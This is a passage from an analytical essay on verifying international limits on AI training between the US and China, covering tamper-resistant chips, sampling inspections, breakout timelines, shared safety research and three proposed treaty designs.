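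A government would accept such a device only if it believed its rival had not hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest several ways to deal with this suspicion in *Part III*, the last of three reports on the technology. The two sides could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. They could also each supply a security processor, with the device locking itself whenever the two processors disagreed. Or each could build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that neither would have to restrain its rival with enclosures the rival had built.

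Both sides would have to watch the factories as well. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take a small random sample of finished devices and examine them thoroughly. If they examine a share s of all devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one of n faulty ones is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Inspectors who examine one device in 1,000 have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one faulty device if 1,000 are faulty, and a chance of more than 99 per cent if 5,000 are. Sampling therefore protects better against a large secret training project, which would need thousands of faulty devices, than against the theft of a finished model, which might need only one.

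Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that only verify conduct from agreements in which the chips enforce a set of rules. They argue that verification alone may be unstable if a party could abandon the limits and gain a decisive advantage before the others could respond. Suppose a country could gain such an advantage by using its data centres for prohibited training for three months, while its rivals needed six months to catch up or impose effective sanctions. The rivals would respond too late even if they detected the violation on the first day. Each side would also know that the other faced the same risk, so a rumour of cheating could lead both to abandon the agreement.

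Chips that blocked prohibited work would make a breakout take longer, because a government that left the agreement would first have to replace them or defeat their protections. Scher and colleagues also discuss the more drastic step of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided against this to preserve the benefits of current AI, and hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement will be enough.

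The most far-reaching version of hardware enforcement would let each signatory halt the others' AI development by withholding a digital key. This would deter a breakout, but any signatory could also use it in an unrelated dispute. Beijing would have good reason to fear that after the November chip rule. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would make abuse harder but also slow the response to a real breakout.

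### Which research rivals can share

If both governments have to trust the same devices, their engineers may need to develop them together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask which kinds of safety research they could share at acceptable risk. They consider four dangers:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it behave better but also makes it more useful.
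- It could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing it, which matters most to whichever country is ahead.
- It could expose secrets. Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon involves information that governments protect for other reasons.
- It could give a participant the chance to do harm, for instance by placing a hidden weakness in software that both sides use.

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" examines four research areas and finds that two of them, verification methods and shared protocols, may be particularly well suited to cooperation. It does not claim that these are definitively the best areas, and it weighs the risks of cooperation without comparing the benefits. Its conclusion about verification has some historical support. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured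 nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped later arms control negotiations.

Countries can also begin cooperating on verification research without a treaty, though sharing research is much easier than letting inspectors into a data centre. Kimpson has published his recordings and code, so a laboratory in Beijing could repeat his analysis and report where it fails. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American researchers have written more AI safety papers with Chinese colleagues since 2017 than with colleagues from any other foreign country, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign authors.

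### Three treaty designs

Verification has a different role in each of three proposed treaties, because each one assumes something different about the governments that would sign it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

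The British institute that helped to pioneer tests for dangerous abilities says that they cannot yet certify a system as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that does badly on such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is a long way from making a weapon. Righetti wants tests clear enough to convince officials that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, whose work the paper also discusses, would instead make developers prove that it is safe. With tests this uncertain, the burden of proof would decide most cases. If Washington demanded proof of danger and Beijing demanded proof of safety, the same treaty would restrain Chinese developers far more than American ones.

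Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their proposed agreement would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as political will grew. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and each would keep its own means of checking the other. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration of chips because they expect each country to assume that the other is hiding some.

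Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) focuses on how a ceiling on training should end. None of the earlier treaties he reviews, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, sets criteria for ending the treaty once its purpose is achieved. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the ceiling. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

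| | Conditional treaty | Staged ban on superintelligence | Five-year ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interdependence** | Harm crosses borders, and competition makes states neglect safety | Superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone | The danger falls on all of humanity, so signatories would press others to join |
| **Belief in the risk** | Moderate: the most capable models need outside scrutiny | Very strong: even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies a long halt | Very strong: comparable to the fear of nuclear war in the 1960s |
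| **Trust** | Considerable: states rely on a shared network of institutes | Low: each leading power checks independently | Limited: states comply mainly to protect their reputations |

The two designs that rely least on trust require governments to believe most strongly in the danger. A government will open its data centres, submit its researchers to interviews and give up more capable models only if it is very afraid of what would happen otherwise. Verification in these designs can therefore make up for a lack of trust only between governments that already share a great deal of understanding.

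The weakest assumption in Finke's paper is that the governments would share that understanding. He notes that leading figures in AI from both countries have signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war, and reasons that governments willing to negotiate a limit would probably share this view. But the signatories did not speak for their governments, and the present US administration rejects such limits. The early stages of Scher and colleagues' agreement could begin before either government held this view, but they would not necessarily lead either government to adopt it.

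Finke's withdrawal clause also raises the problem of quick breakouts. He chose four months because no one has built a frontier data centre in less time, so signatories would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up. But a signatory that already had its data centres would not need to build anything. If the United States gave notice while China was seven months behind, China probably could not close the gap in four months.

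### Does inspection already require trust?

Sceptics can object that verification requires much of the trust it is supposed to replace. A government has to let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable facilities before inspections have produced any evidence, and both sides have to agree beforehand on what the inspectors should look for.

The objection about trust is partly right, and the formula for risky diplomatic steps shows to what extent. If a limit on training brings a gain of 2 when the other side is honest and a loss of 3 when it cheats, a country needs to believe the other side is at least 60 per cent likely to be honest. Suppose inspections catch four out of five violations early enough to prevent the loss. The expected loss from a dishonest partner then drops to 0.6, and the required trust falls to 23 per cent. If the inspectors also learn secrets, and this harms the inspected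 country by 0.5 whether or not its rival is honest, the required trust rises to 42 per cent. Once that harm exceeds about 1, an agreement with inspections requires more trust than one without them.

Verification can greatly reduce the trust that a government needs, but only if inspections reveal little beyond compliance, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified. The strongest argument for the new devices is that they might confirm compliance without exposing models or data. A government that relies on them has to trust that a sensor works, that nobody altered a chip in the factory and that permitted work was recorded honestly, all of which are much easier to test than whether its rival means well.

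The objection about shared understanding is harder to answer. Inspectors need to know which chips count, which kinds of computing count as training and what happens after an alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, and what should follow when someone detects a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect compliance with a technical rule may not remove the danger the rule was meant to address. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of misinformation would have little reason to care whether its rival's training runs stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, even if it could check reliably.

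Little historical evidence suggests that inspections can begin before rivals have any trust in each other. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed Gorbachev's reassurances, and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Neither case shows two deeply distrustful rivals accepting intrusive inspections of a technology that both considered decisive.

A small trial would test the objection. The two governments could each choose one older data centre that holds no frontier models, let the other side's engineers attach sensors to it, and see whether both sides reached the same conclusions about what the chips had been doing. Baker and colleagues recommend similar pilot programmes, including voluntary ones by companies and joint work between safety institutes. If the trial failed, neither country would have revealed much. If it worked, the engineers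 would have begun to agree on what an inspection should look for, and each government would have some experience of how the other responds to difficult questions from inspectors.
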